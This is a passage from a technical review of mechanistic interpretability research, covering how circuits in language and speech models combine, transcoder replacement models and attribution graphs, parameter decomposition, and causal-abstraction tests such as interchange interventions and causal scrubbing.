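Ablation may itself create some of these interactions. It gives later layers values that may never occur on any real input, and their response could be an artifact of those values. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, avoided this problem by first studying intact models. On about 100,000 tokens of text, they compared the directions of the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream.

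In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tended to push in opposite directions. The average cosine between their vectors was about −0.2, which means that the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first wrote if the vectors have equal length. Layers further apart were mostly unrelated or pushed the same way. The opposition isn't a coincidence, because when Patrawala and colleagues made a layer's contribution stronger or weaker, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

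They interpret this as one layer adding candidate features and the next removing the unsuitable ones. If so, a feature found in one layer's output may be gone a layer later. Two layers can work in opposite directions without interacting in the formula's sense, as they do when they always oppose each other by a fixed amount. The adjustment is better evidence of an interaction, although nobody has yet measured how it affects the damage from removing both layers.

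The pattern doesn't clearly meet Simon's condition. Only neighbouring layers oppose each other, but layer 10 corrects layer 9 and layer 11 corrects layer 10, so there is no obvious place to divide the model into groups. Researchers have worked out many of the best-known circuits in GPT-2, one of the two families without this pattern, and the parts of newer models may be harder to study separately.

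### One set of heads, two tasks

If parts combine in a regular way, a circuit for one task should help us understand others. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested this on GPT-2 Medium in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They first checked that the model completes indirect-object sentences in much the same way as GPT-2 small. They then gave it the Colored Objects task, where a prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the pencil's colour.

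Of the 32 most important heads, 25 belong to both circuits. In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word ("pencil" or a name), and late heads copy the answer from earlier in the prompt. In the indirect-object task, some middle heads keep the copying heads from attending to the wrong name. In Colored Objects, different middle heads pass the copying heads information about which object the question is about. When Merullo and colleagues stopped these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about chance for three colours.

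Even when intact, the model was only 49.6% accurate on this task, although it always named one of the three colours. The heads that suppress the wrong name in the other task were active here too, but they attended to all three colours about equally. Merullo and colleagues predicted that the model would do better if these heads suppressed only the wrong colours. They forced three of these heads, and one negative name mover, to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

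This intervention made the copying heads pay less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the indirect-object circuit, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The result matters because Merullo and colleagues had used an explanation from one task to correctly predict how parts would affect one another in a different task. The intervention doesn't give the model a new skill, since the researchers had to know the answer to choose which colours to suppress.

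They also tried the two changes separately. The negative name mover alone raised accuracy by 28.5 points and the other three heads alone by 31.9, while all four together raised it by 44.1. The separate gains add up to 60.4 points, so the interaction is −16.3 points. Part of this shortfall is unavoidable, because a gain of 60.4 points would put accuracy at 110%.

Merullo and colleagues chose two tasks they expected to have similar solutions. They found essentially no overlap between the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small and a circuit for judging which number is greater, but they admit that they have no exact way to measure overlap. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes that researchers should assume neither that a circuit will work in a new setting nor that it will fail. In one of its experiments, heads chosen with symbolic prompts also influenced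 the model's answers to questions in ordinary language. However, both tasks required a "yes" or "no" answer, so the shared heads might weigh the evidence or might only produce the answer.

### Joining circuits by listing their parts

The simplest way to join two circuits is to take their union, keeping every component that belongs to either. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tried this with a 58-million-parameter transformer they had trained to edit strings of symbols. Its tasks included copying a string, repeating it (ABC becomes ABCABC), reversing it (CBA), swapping the first and last symbols, and "echo", which adds the last symbol again (ABCC). They found a circuit of neurons for each task and fixed all the other neurons at their average values. The table shows how often the circuits and their unions produced exactly the right string.

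| Circuits joined | Task | First circuit alone | Second circuit alone | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap and reverse | Reverse | 27% | 96% | 45% |
| Repeat and reverse | Copy | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| Repeat and reverse | Echo | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| Swap and repeat | Reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% |
| Swap and repeat | Repeat | 0% | 86% | 0% |

A union of two circuits can do worse than the better of the two, so a circuit's neurons don't simply add their abilities to the network. The reverse circuit loses more than half of its accuracy when joined with the swap circuit, and the repeat circuit stops working altogether. Yet the full model, which contains every neuron in both the swap and reverse circuits, reverses strings correctly 99% of the time. Whatever lets the two sets of neurons work together must therefore come from neurons outside both circuits, or from the way those neurons vary with the input.

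The union of repeat and reverse is more surprising because it can do a task that neither circuit can do alone. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding the reverse circuit shifts the repeat circuit's activations into a region where the model performs a different task. This could plausibly produce an echo. After writing ABC, the repeat circuit would continue with A and the reverse circuit would start with C, so a mixture might write C and then stop.

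A less interesting explanation, though, is that the union may happen to include enough of the neurons that the full model normally uses for echoing. The full model echoes almost perfectly, and the union contains more of it than either circuit does. Researchers could check this by adding the same number of randomly chosen neurons to the repeat circuit instead.

The score for a union also depends on the order of the circuits. Mondorf and colleagues held the neurons outside both circuits at their average values for the first circuit's task. The union of swap and reverse is therefore a different network from the union of reverse and swap, although both contain the same neurons.

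### Two steps of arithmetic

Many real tasks require a model to perform several steps in order, whereas string operations are alternatives to one another. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied arithmetic problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. They found one circuit for addition and subtraction, another for multiplication and division, and a third for the two-step task, then compared the third with the union of the first two.

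The circuit and the union of the two single-step circuits shared 69 of their 100 most important connections. As a baseline, the two single-step circuits shared 51 of their top 100 with each other. The overlap with the union was proportionally smaller in longer lists, at 470 of the top 1,000.

They also used the union to guide fine-tuning on two-step sums. The fine-tuning method adds a small number of trainable weights to each layer, and they gave five layers more of these weights than the others. Accuracy reached 67.2% when they chose the five layers using the two-step circuit, 65.5% when they used the union, and 62.3% when they chose at random. Before fine-tuning, the model got only 0.9% of the sums right.

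The union is a useful guide to where two-step arithmetic happens, but the test is indirect because the union only selected the layers, and the whole model did the calculations. There is also reason to expect the union to be incomplete. To solve (61 − 45) × 45, the model has to pass 16 from the subtraction to the multiplication. When it solves "61 − 45" alone, it only has to output 16, and when it solves "16 × 45" alone, it reads both numbers from the prompt. Neither task uses the connection between the two steps, so a search on single-step problems could easily miss it.

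### Thirty-nine circuits for speech

Two circuits are a small fraction of what a model contains. *CircuitTree* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, preprint, October 2026) joined 39 circuits from HuBERT, a 12-layer transformer for speech. Each circuit detects whether a recorded syllable contains a particular English phoneme, a basic speech sound such as the "b" in "bat". Fifteen of the circuits are for vowels and 24 are for consonants.

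For pairs of vowels, a plain union did much worse than running the two circuits separately. Wei and colleagues give two reasons. First, some circuits keep 2% to 3% of the weights and others 15% to 20%, so a union behaves much like its denser member. Second, a weight that one circuit needs may harm the other. This interference can occur whether or not the features they use overlap. However, Wei and colleagues also cite an experiment on GPT-2 by Yu and colleagues (2025), in which a plain union of two circuits largely kept the abilities of both.

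To correct for density, they rescale each circuit's part of a weight matrix by

scale = t / d

where d is the fraction of the matrix that the circuit keeps and t is the geometric mean of those fractions over all the circuits. If one circuit keeps 2% of a matrix and another keeps 18%, t is √(0.02 × 0.18), or 6%. The scale is 3 for the sparse circuit and a third for the dense one. They limit the scale to between 0.05 and 5.

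To deal with interference, they merge the circuits one matrix at a time, from the input to the output:

1. Replace the circuits' separate versions of a matrix with one shared version.
2. Measure how well each circuit still detects its phoneme, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses.
3. Keep the shared version only if every circuit's F1 stays within 0.02 of its value before merging. Otherwise, each circuit goes back to what it had.

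With many circuits, the order of merging matters, which it wouldn't if the circuits didn't interact. Wei and colleagues first added vowels one at a time to a growing group. They then tried a tree, merging single circuits into pairs, pairs into fours, and so on. In the tree, two phonemes that already share a matrix keep sharing it even if a later merge with a third fails. When choosing among all 15 vowels, the separate circuits were 82.3% accurate, the tree 81.8%, and the growing group 77.9%, compared with 86.4% for the full HuBERT model.

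The final system transcribes syllables made of one consonant and one vowel, such as "ba" or "ab". Another circuit decides whether the consonant or the vowel comes first, and the merged consonant and vowel circuits then identify them. The system got 64.8% of syllables right, compared with 66.0% when all 39 circuits were kept separate. Wei and colleagues report that the phonemes share 99.5% of the matrices, but this counts any matrix that at least two phonemes share. All the phonemes share only 30.3% of the matrices, and the system keeps separate versions wherever sharing failed.

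### How a union can work without matching the model

The merging rule rejects every change that noticeably harms a phoneme's detector, so the detectors were bound to keep most of their accuracy. It is still impressive that so many circuits can share weights with so little loss. When two circuits conflict, the rule separates them. A researcher would want to study these conflicts to learn how HuBERT handles all its phonemes at once, but the finished system is built to avoid them.

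The rule didn't select for accuracy on whole syllables, so that result is a fairer test of whether the pieces work together. But Wei and colleagues designed the procedure that joins a consonant to a vowel. It determines their order first, then identifies each sound, then puts the two into a template. HuBERT may not work this way. Rescaling also changes the strength of the weights, so the merged network is not simply a part of the original.

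Different mergers can also work about equally well. Wei and colleagues got 82.2% accuracy when they merged the most similar vowels first and 81.8% when they followed the fixed tree. The two orders can leave different groups of phonemes sharing a matrix, and we can't tell from the accuracy figures which arrangement, if either, HuBERT uses.

A better test would compare interactions between parts. Researchers could remove the weights for "b", the weights for "p", and then both together, first from the merged system and then from the full model with an ordinary readout. If the merged system combines its parts as HuBERT does, the three amounts of damage should match, and so should the interaction. This extends the completeness test that Wang, Variengien and colleagues used on a single circuit. Testing all 741 pairs of the 39 circuits would take a lot of computation, but even a sample would provide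 evidence that accuracy can't provide. The unions of string circuits need the same check, since Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee complete circuits.

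## Replacing the whole model with interpretable parts

Joining circuits tests only the parts researchers have already found. A stricter test is to replace a model's components with readable versions and see what the model can still do. Anything the researchers left out or misunderstood can then cause mistakes, including in behaviours they never thought to study.

An early success involved the neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how the network builds these curve detectors from simpler ones. To check their account, they set the weights for new curve detectors by hand and replaced the learned ones with them. The hand-written neurons responded to curves in much the same way as the originals. But the rest of the network was unchanged, so the new detectors received normal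 inputs and no other replacements added errors.

### How errors build up

Suppose a model has 30 layers, and an interpretable replacement for each layer keeps 99% of what matters. If the losses are independent, about 74% (0.99^30) remains after all 30 layers are replaced. At 95% per layer, only about 21% would remain.

Real errors need not be independent, because each layer works on the output of earlier ones. Suppose each replacement adds a new error of size 1, and each layer multiplies the error it receives by g. The total error after layer l is

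e(l) = g × e(l−1) + 1

After 30 layers, the error is 30 if g is 1, about 165 if g is 1.1, and less than 10 if g is 0.9.

Replacing several parts at once could do more or less damage than the errors of the individual replacements suggest. Researchers usually train a replacement on the original model's internal values, so errors from an earlier replacement give it inputs unlike those it was trained on, and it may do worse on them. But later layers sometimes compensate for damage, as in the Hydra effect, and errors in opposite directions can cancel. Researchers can therefore only find out how well the replacements work together by running them together.

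### The cost of one sparse autoencoder

Researchers can also test a sparse autoencoder by replacing the vector at some layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it and running the rest of the model on the result. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did this in GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature autoencoder. GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation.

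That rise in loss came from a substitution at a single layer. Loss falls slowly as developers spend more on training, so a small rise can cancel out the gains from much of that spending. Even a perfect autoencoder would describe only what a layer's vector contains, not how the model computed it.

### Replacing every MLP layer

Transcoders replace the calculation itself. The ones that Ameisen and colleagues put into their 18-layer model are cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, the features' values there are

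a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) x(l))

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest alone. The transcoder's version of the MLP output at layer l adds up contributions from features at that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ(l) = Σ W_dec(k→l) a(k), for k = 1 to l

Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ(l) and the real output at every layer, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

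Letting features write to several layers shortens the explanation. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain in which Copenhagen features activated more Copenhagen features. Cross-layer transcoders put all of these features in layer 1.

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

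If an 11.5% error were an independent loss at each of the 17 layers with an MLP, only about 13% of the original would survive. Yet the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. These percentages measure different things, since a model can predict the right token even when its internal values are well off. The replacement also benefited from using the original's attention layers.

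### Correcting the errors for one prompt

To get closer to the original, Ameisen and colleagues build a separate version of the replacement for each prompt, called a local replacement model:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record where each attention head attends and how much normalisation rescales each vector, and hold both fixed.
2. At every layer and token position, subtract the transcoder's output from the real MLP output.
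3. Add the difference back as a constant, called an error node.

If the real output along some direction is 10 and the transcoder gives 7, the error node adds the missing 3. The local model's outputs therefore match the original model's exactly on that prompt. This would happen however poor the transcoder was, so the match is not evidence that its features are right.

With attention and normalisation fixed, features affect one another in a simple way. The direct effect of feature s on feature t is

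A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the value of s on this prompt and w(s→t) is the combined weight of every direct route between them. A feature with a value of 3 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1.5. Adding up all the incoming effects, including those from error nodes, gives the value of t before its threshold.

An attribution graph shows the features and error nodes as points and these effects as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the points and arrows that most influence the answer. This usually removes about 90% of the points and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They then group similar features by hand.

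*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* includes a graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". Claude could have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, and the graph does contain such a shortcut alongside the two-step route. The researchers tested the middle step in the original Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

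This is strong evidence that Claude uses a representation of the state on this prompt. Other experiments of this kind are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers hold MLP outputs fixed across the layers where they intervene, so a direct effect of one feature on another within those layers is almost bound to agree with the graph. Effects that pass through several features, and effects on the final answer, are more useful to check. To change the answer, the researchers often had to set a feature to a negative multiple of its usual value, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

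Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs more systematically. Over 20 prompts, they compared the influence that the graph predicted one feature would have on another with the effect of ablating the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They then perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the models diverged further with every layer, above all in the size of the changes. Error nodes make the two models match on the original prompt, but these nodes are constants, so errors build up again as soon as anything changes.

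### How often the graphs help

The researchers estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are from that quarter, and even for these prompts the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Error nodes are one reason for the failures. Nothing points into an error node, so a researcher who traces an answer back to one can go no further. When the 18-layer model completed the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", 61% of the influence on the answer traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest started at error nodes. With ordinary transcoders, 37% traced back to the prompt.

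In a worse case, a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitalization asked for malicious software. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find out what had triggered the refusal. Safety researchers particularly want to understand prompts like this one, but transcoders are likely to do badly on them because the text is so unlike ordinary writing.

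### Why a graph for one prompt doesn't describe the model

The graph for the Dallas prompt contains error nodes and attention patterns from that prompt alone. To study how Claude handles a different question, a researcher would have to run Claude again and build another graph.

Fixing the attention patterns also removes part of the explanation. For example, an induction head can complete "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph shows that the earlier "Sally" made this completion more likely, but not why the model attended to it, which is the whole mechanism. The same is true of multiple-choice questions, where the graph traces the answer "B" to the option labelled B but leaves out how the model identified that option as correct.

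Graphs also omit inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that favour declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. On a question about Michael Jordan, the suppressed features have a value of zero and don't appear in the graph, although their inactivity is part of why Claude answers.

Even when two prompts have the same answer, their graphs may have little in common. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and features became more specialised as the transcoder grew. A larger transcoder reproduces the model more accurately but can make it harder to see what different prompts share.

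One way to get a more general picture is to start from the virtual weights between features, which apply to every prompt, and use statistics from many prompts to filter out interference weights. If V is the virtual weight from s to t, Ameisen and colleagues calculate

V × E[a(s) a(t)] / E[a(t)]

where E is an average over a large body of text. If V is 2 but the features are never active together, the result is 0, so the calculation removes a weight that the model apparently never uses. It also removes some that matter, though. When one feature reliably suppresses another, the two are never active together either.

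Looking only at features that are active in two-digit addition worked better, and most of the connections between them made sense. But this again explains only one task. Ameisen and colleagues say that circuit research should aim for units and connections that are valid for all inputs, and that their graphs don't achieve this.

### Right outputs from the wrong mechanism

A transcoder could reproduce a layer almost perfectly and still work differently from it. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a simple case in which this happens. The original model takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, which needs two neurons per number:

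|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random inputs, most of whose entries are zero, learns almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear far more often than it would by chance. The transcoder now developed a feature that responds to p as a whole and outputs p:

p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

Here p·x is the sum of the first three numbers, and λ and b are constants. For example, if λ is 1 and b is 2, the input p gives 3 − 2 = 1, so the feature correctly outputs (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). If only one of the first three numbers is 1 and the rest are zero, the feature stays inactive.

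The original model doesn't treat the data point p specially, but the transcoder has memorised it. Memorising p reduces the training penalty on active features, because the normal method needs three active features for p and the memorised one needs only one. Olah found that memorisation depended on how often p appeared multiplied by the strength of this penalty. It was already visible when p made up 5% of the data.

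If the first number rises slightly, from 1 to 1.1, the original's output becomes (1.1, 1, 1, 0, …). With the constants above, the memorised feature gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 0, …), because it treats the three numbers as a unit. Olah therefore proposes training a transcoder to match both the layer's outputs and its Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the toy model, this removed the memorised feature, although some of the ordinary features were still slightly off.

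Olah calls the note very preliminary and gives reasons to be cautious about matching the Jacobian. A transcoder might learn to match it by using features that are barely active. A perfect match could also be a mistake in a real model, where part of the Jacobian is a by-product of superposition.

An ordinary transcoder's method can differ only so much from the model's, because the transcoder has to match the model's internal values after every layer. Similarly, two sorting programs with the same memory contents after every step would almost have to use the same method. Cross-layer transcoders are less constrained, because a feature in an early layer can supply the output of a later one.

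*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem with a small network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means "exclusive or". The network's first layer computes the two XORs and its second layer combines them. The transcoder instead computed the final answer directly from the four inputs, using first-layer features and none in the second layer. Its outputs were right for all 16 combinations of true and false, so checking them could not reveal the missing step. The sparsity penalty encourages this because having an already active feature write to another layer adds little to the penalty.

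The Copenhagen example could be a real case of an unfaithful explanation. With ordinary transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and features for the city and the country then reinforce each other over several layers. None of these interactions appear in the cross-layer graph. Ameisen and colleagues accept that if the original model does work this way, the cross-layer graph's shorter explanation is unfaithful.

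### Testing transcoders on a mechanism that researchers already knew

In a large model, researchers usually don't know the right mechanism, so they can't tell when a transcoder has found the wrong one. The interpretability company Goodfire therefore tried cross-layer transcoders on a behaviour of GPT-2 small that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already analysed in 2023. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should complete the year with a number above 11. Hanna and colleagues had found MLP neurons that suppress numbers below the starting year and promote numbers above it, whatever that year is.

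Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a transcoder with 589,824 features and a token accuracy of 59%. The graph for the 1711 prompt led to clearly relevant features, including one that was active in text just before the later dates in a list, even when a date was in Roman numerals.

But when the researchers varied the starting year, some features behaved differently from the known neurons. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" promoted large numbers, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. For example, it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another feature affected the answer only for starting years from 1706 to 1714, and promoted numbers from about 10 to 30.

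The transcoder may have split one general comparison into many narrow ones, each covering a range of years. If so, someone with only the graph for 1711 would correctly identify the features that matter there but misunderstand how the model compares numbers. The evidence is limited because the researchers picked the features from a single prompt and then selected the clearest examples by hand. A different selection might have included features closer to the known neurons.

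### Tying a readable model to an ordinary one

Researchers can train a second model that is easier to read and keep its internal values aligned with the original's, instead of approximating the original's layers one by one. Gao and colleagues tried this with their weight-sparse transformers. A bridge before each attention layer and each MLP layer has one part that translates the original dense model's internal values into the sparse model's and another that translates them back.

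The researchers train these translations to be accurate, and during training they also test whether part of one model can substitute for part of the other. They run hybrids that begin in one model and cross a bridge into the other, and they train the sparse model so that the hybrids' predictions match the dense model's. Unlike the replacement model of Ameisen and colleagues, the sparse model has its own attention layers, so it could also explain why a model attends where it does.

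They tried the bridges on two tasks with four-layer models. In one, the model has to close a string. They found a channel in the sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. They gave the model a string that opened with a double mark, changed this channel to the value it has for a single mark, and sent the change across the bridge to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In the other task, the model has to end "while True" with a colon and "return True" with a new line. A similar change made the dense model more likely to put a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

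So a change that makes sense in the sparse model can have the corresponding effect in the dense one. This shows that a bridge can translate between the two models' representations of the type of quotation mark, but not that the dense model computes the type in the same steps. The models need to agree only where a bridge connects them, so between bridges a sparse layer could use a different method from the dense layer, just as a transcoder can. Drori also objects that a circuit pruned from a sparse model may not match even that model.

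Gao and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. They suggest building bridged models for narrow but important kinds of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, because sparse models need so much compute.

### Splitting up the original weights

Parameter decomposition avoids training a substitute. It splits the model's own weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the original. Each piece is the product of two vectors, u and v. It reads how much of the input lies along v and writes that amount along u. A weight matrix W is then

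W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where Δ is whatever the pieces leave over. With every piece in place, the model is exactly the original, so there are no reconstruction errors to build up.

Many different sets of pieces can add up to the same matrix. For example, we can write the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) as three pieces of strength 1, which read and write along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). We can also write it as two pieces, one of strength 1.5 along (1, 1) and one of strength 0.5 along (1, −1). Both versions turn the input (1, −1) into the correct output, (1, −1), but the first uses two of its pieces and the second uses only one. If most inputs look like (1, 1) or (1, −1), the second version is the simpler account of what the matrix does. So researchers need to know what inputs the model receives before they can choose between them.

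In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) present adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), a method that looks for pieces such that only a few matter on any given input. Removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, must not change the model's output. VPD tests this with the adversarial search mentioned earlier, to guard against removals whose effects happen to cancel.

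The requirement also affects whether explanations of separate inputs can be combined. A circuit that works only when everything else is switched off may stop working once another circuit is added, as happened with the unions of string circuits. If a piece makes no difference on an input, whichever other pieces are present, researchers can leave it out of their explanation of that input and still use it to explain others. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that descriptions made of such pieces should combine into a description of the whole model.

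Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. For a given number of active pieces, VPD reproduced the model's behaviour better than transcoders did, and its pieces were about as easy to interpret. VPD was also less likely to split one function into many narrow ones. The method covers attention layers as well, where its pieces often span several heads. For example, one set of pieces performs the previous-token step that earlier researchers had assigned to single heads. The researchers also used what they had learned to edit the weights by hand and change how the model predicts words for emotions. The edit was a proof of concept, but this kind of test is difficult with transcoders, because their features don't correspond to particular weights in the original model.

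### Moving to larger models

Extending this to larger models may mean giving up some of these advantages. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested VPD on single weight matrices from larger models. They gave a language model four passages on which one piece was active and a fifth on which a different piece was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. For a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, the success rate with VPD's pieces was 20%, the same as guessing, so there was no sign that the pieces had a recognisable meaning. The success rate with pieces from the researchers' own method, ASPD, was 62%. ASPD's pieces were also less redundant. The average overlap between the tokens on which two pieces were active was 0.03, compared with 0.44 for VPD.

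The comparison may be unfair to VPD, which Bushnaq and colleagues had used to decompose a whole model at once. VPD also learns partly from changes in the model's final output, and in a deep model that signal has to pass back through many layers. ASPD instead learns from the output of the matrix it splits, and it ties each piece to a feature in the model's internal values, so the piece is active only when the feature is.

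To make this work, Cao and colleagues dropped two of VPD's requirements, that the pieces add up to the original weights and that they withstand arbitrary removals. They had tried adding both, with mixed or negative effects. As a result, ASPD's pieces are closer to a transcoder's features than to a division of the original weights, and Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their approach. ASPD's pieces could therefore reproduce a matrix's output through a different computation, as in Olah's toy model.

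ASPD recovered familiar mechanisms in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit without using labels from earlier research. It found pieces that detect repeated names, pieces that perform induction, and the pieces they feed, which steer attention away from the repeated name. In the main comparison, however, Cao and colleagues decomposed only one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B. Because only one matrix was replaced at a time, errors could not build up from layer to layer.

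## Proving or bounding how far an assembled explanation holds

Running a replacement model shows how well an explanation works on the inputs tested. To say more, researchers need an exact definition of what it means for a network to follow an algorithm. They also need a way to bound how wrong the explanation could be on all other inputs.

### Swapping a partial sum

Atticus Geiger and colleagues have been developing causal abstraction for neural networks since 2021. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if researchers can match each of the algorithm's variables to some part of the network's internal values, so that changing a variable has the same effect on the answer as making the matching change inside the network.

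*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) uses sums of three numbers from 1 to 10 as an example. Suppose we think a network solves 2 + 3 + 4 by first computing 2 + 3 = 5 and then adding 4. To test this, we run it on another sum, such as 6 + 1 + 8, and save the internal values that supposedly hold the partial sum, 7. We then run 2 + 3 + 4 again, replacing the original values with the saved ones. If we are right, the network should now give 7 + 4 = 11. If the saved values held only the first number, it would give 6 + 3 + 4 = 13. If they held the whole total, it would give 15, and if they held nothing relevant, it would still give 9.

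This swap, called an interchange intervention, is a form of activation patching in which the algorithm predicts the exact answer. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

A partial sum may be spread over many neurons, so researchers also have to find it. Distributed alignment search looks for it by learning a rotation of the network's internal values, after which a fixed number of the new coordinates should hold the sum. Training adjusts the rotation so that swapping those coordinates makes the network give the algorithm's answers as often as possible.

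Pîslar and colleagues applied this to a GPT-2 small they had fine-tuned to get every three-number sum right. They could locate each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, no partial sum accounted for all the swaps. The sum of the first two numbers came closest, probably because GPT-2 processes the second number with access to the first but not the third.

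One hypothesis, that the network holds the total and outputs it, passed perfectly at every layer, but it is trivial. If researchers copy everything that affects the answer from one run into another, the second run will give the first run's answer whatever steps the network uses.

### Different algorithms for different inputs

An accuracy of 70% is hard to interpret because the algorithm could be right for most inputs and wrong for the rest, or misleading about all of them. Pîslar and colleagues therefore allow an explanation to use different algorithms for different inputs. For example, the network might start by adding the first two numbers when the first number is small, and the last two when it is larger. They assign inputs that no proposed algorithm fits to the trivial algorithm, and measure the strength of the combined explanation by the share of inputs assigned to the other algorithms.

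To choose the inputs for each algorithm, they tested swaps between all pairs of inputs. They then found the largest group they could on which one algorithm stayed above a chosen accuracy, removed that group, and repeated the search on the rest.

The second task was to evaluate 64 logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". At layer 10, when every swap had to succeed, no single algorithm covered more than half of the inputs, but one combination of algorithms covered 75% and another 88%. When only 80% of swaps had to succeed, single algorithms already covered all the inputs, so combining them gained nothing.

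These figures may overstate how good the combinations are. The search picks inputs because the swaps between them succeed, so a perfect score on those inputs is partly a result of the selection. The groups also don't have to follow any simple rule, and without one, nobody can predict which algorithm the network will use on a new input.

### Replacing what shouldn't matter

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests the opposite kind of prediction, that a change will make no difference. If some internal values depend only on the sum of the first two numbers, then for 2 + 3 + 4 we can replace them with the values from any other input with the same partial sum, such as 1 + 4 + 9. We can replace values that the explanation calls irrelevant with values from a completely random input. Researchers make such replacements at every step of the proposed calculation,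 drawing a new input for each, and measure how much the loss rises:

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_original)

L_random is the loss when the network's answers are shuffled among the inputs. If the original loss is 0.1, the shuffled loss is 4.1 and the scrubbed loss is 1.1, the explanation recovers 3 of the 4 points of loss that shuffling adds, or 75%.

A score near 100% means the information the explanation discards has little effect on average performance. The test is demanding for a detailed explanation, as Gao and colleagues found with their sparse circuits. But an explanation in which everything counts as relevant discards nothing and always scores 100%. And because the score is an average, improvements on some inputs can cancel out worse performance on others.

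### When the mapping does the work

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers may use any reversible function to translate between a layer's internal values and the algorithm's variables. They proved that any algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of any network, under five conditions:

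1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. No two inputs produce the same internal values at any layer.
3. At every layer, some setting of the internal values produces each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

These conditions are fairly weak. The second almost always holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every output.

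Roughly speaking, the theorem holds because a complicated enough mapping can itself carry out the algorithm, regardless of how the network computes its answers. The internal values identify the input, so the mapping can recover the input and compute the algorithm's variables from it. After a swap, the mapping can set the internal values to ones that make the network give the required answer.

The theorem guarantees only that such a mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn some. They first trained small three-layer networks on a task with two pairs of items, where the answer is yes if the items are equal in both pairs or in neither. With rotations, they could find the two intermediate comparisons, one for each pair, in the early layers but much less well in the third, which would normally suggest where the network uses them. With a flexible non-linear mapping, they found the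 comparisons almost perfectly in every layer, and could reach over 80% accuracy even in a network with random weights.

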